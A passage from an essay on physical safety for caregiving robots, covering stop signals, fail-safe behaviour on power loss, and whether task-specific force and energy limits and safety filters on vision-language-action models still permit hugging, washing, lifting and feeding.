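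Any one of these signals should be enough. If a pull, a word and a button each failed one time in ten, independently, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. That figure is too optimistic because a frightened person may freeze and not pull, speak or press anything. The time limit still works in that case because it doesn't require the person to do anything.

The robot also has to stop safely. HazardArena's layer and the braking filter can both bring a robot to a standstill, which is sensible when an arm is about to hit a cup but would trap a person in an embrace. HuggieBot's joints are hard to push back while they have power, so if its software crashed during a hug, the user would need the emergency stop or someone's help to get out. Cutting the power doesn't always release the person safely. Brakes that lock without power would hold them in place, and joints that go limp could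 drop a heavy arm on them.

A robot that hugs should therefore open its arms when it loses power, for example with springs that pull them open unless the motors hold them closed. A hand that strokes should lift away from the skin. A robot that is supporting someone's weight should lower them slowly onto a bed or chair, which requires a backup battery. These responses conflict, because opening the arms would drop a person the robot was lifting. The limiter must therefore be set to the right response before contact begins. Like force limits that change with the task, this setting should come from a switch or the design of the machine, not from the language model.

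### Whether tight limits make care impossible

Critics of strict limits can point out that care requires force. Holding up someone's upper body may take 300 newtons, more than twice the factory limit for lasting contact with the chest and 75 times the cap on the stroking hand. Washing someone's face would break the factory rule against contact with the head. A robot with one cautious limit for every task couldn't do most of this work, and leaving a person unwashed or unable to get up also harms them.

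The results from Huang and colleagues partly support the critics. Their filter stopped every collision, but π0.5 then completed only 5 percent of its tasks, because the filter pushed the arm into positions that the VLA had never encountered in training. Training on human demonstrations that followed several different paths raised success with the filter to between 65 and 90 percent, depending on the task and the type of demonstration. The retrained models still needed the filter, because without it they collided in 20 to 35 percent of runs with familiar obstacles and in at least half of runs with unfamiliar ones.

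Römer and colleagues provide the best evidence against the objection, because they tested tasks close to people. Their robot sorted blocks beside a moving hand, took blocks from someone's hand and brought food on a fork to a mouth. The impact energy limit was 0.265 joules for a hand that could move away, 0.014 for a hand that might get trapped, and 0.001 for the fork, because it could hit an eye. If the moving part of the arm behaves like a 2-kilogram weight, those limits correspond to speeds of about 51, 12 and 3 centimetres per second. With the filter, the robot completed about as many tasks as without it and broke no limits in the tests.

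The braking filter worked better than a barrier function because slowing down keeps the arm on the kind of path the model was trained on. In the sorting task, it succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the barrier function. But the feeding robot succeeded in only 63 percent of its trials, with or without the filter, and those trials used a printed face with a hole for the mouth. The team also tried it with a real person but reports no success rate. Feeding is also gentle work, so the results are weak evidence about lifting.

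The objection holds for a single limit on every task and for filters added to a model that has never practised with them, but it is weak against limits that vary with the task. A lifting machine can have broad supports, slow motors and a high force limit, while a separate hand for stroking or comforting can have motors too weak to lift anyone. A strict limit does the least harm to affectionate touch. If the ideal stroke is 5 newtons and the limiter allows only 4, the person gets a slightly lighter stroke.
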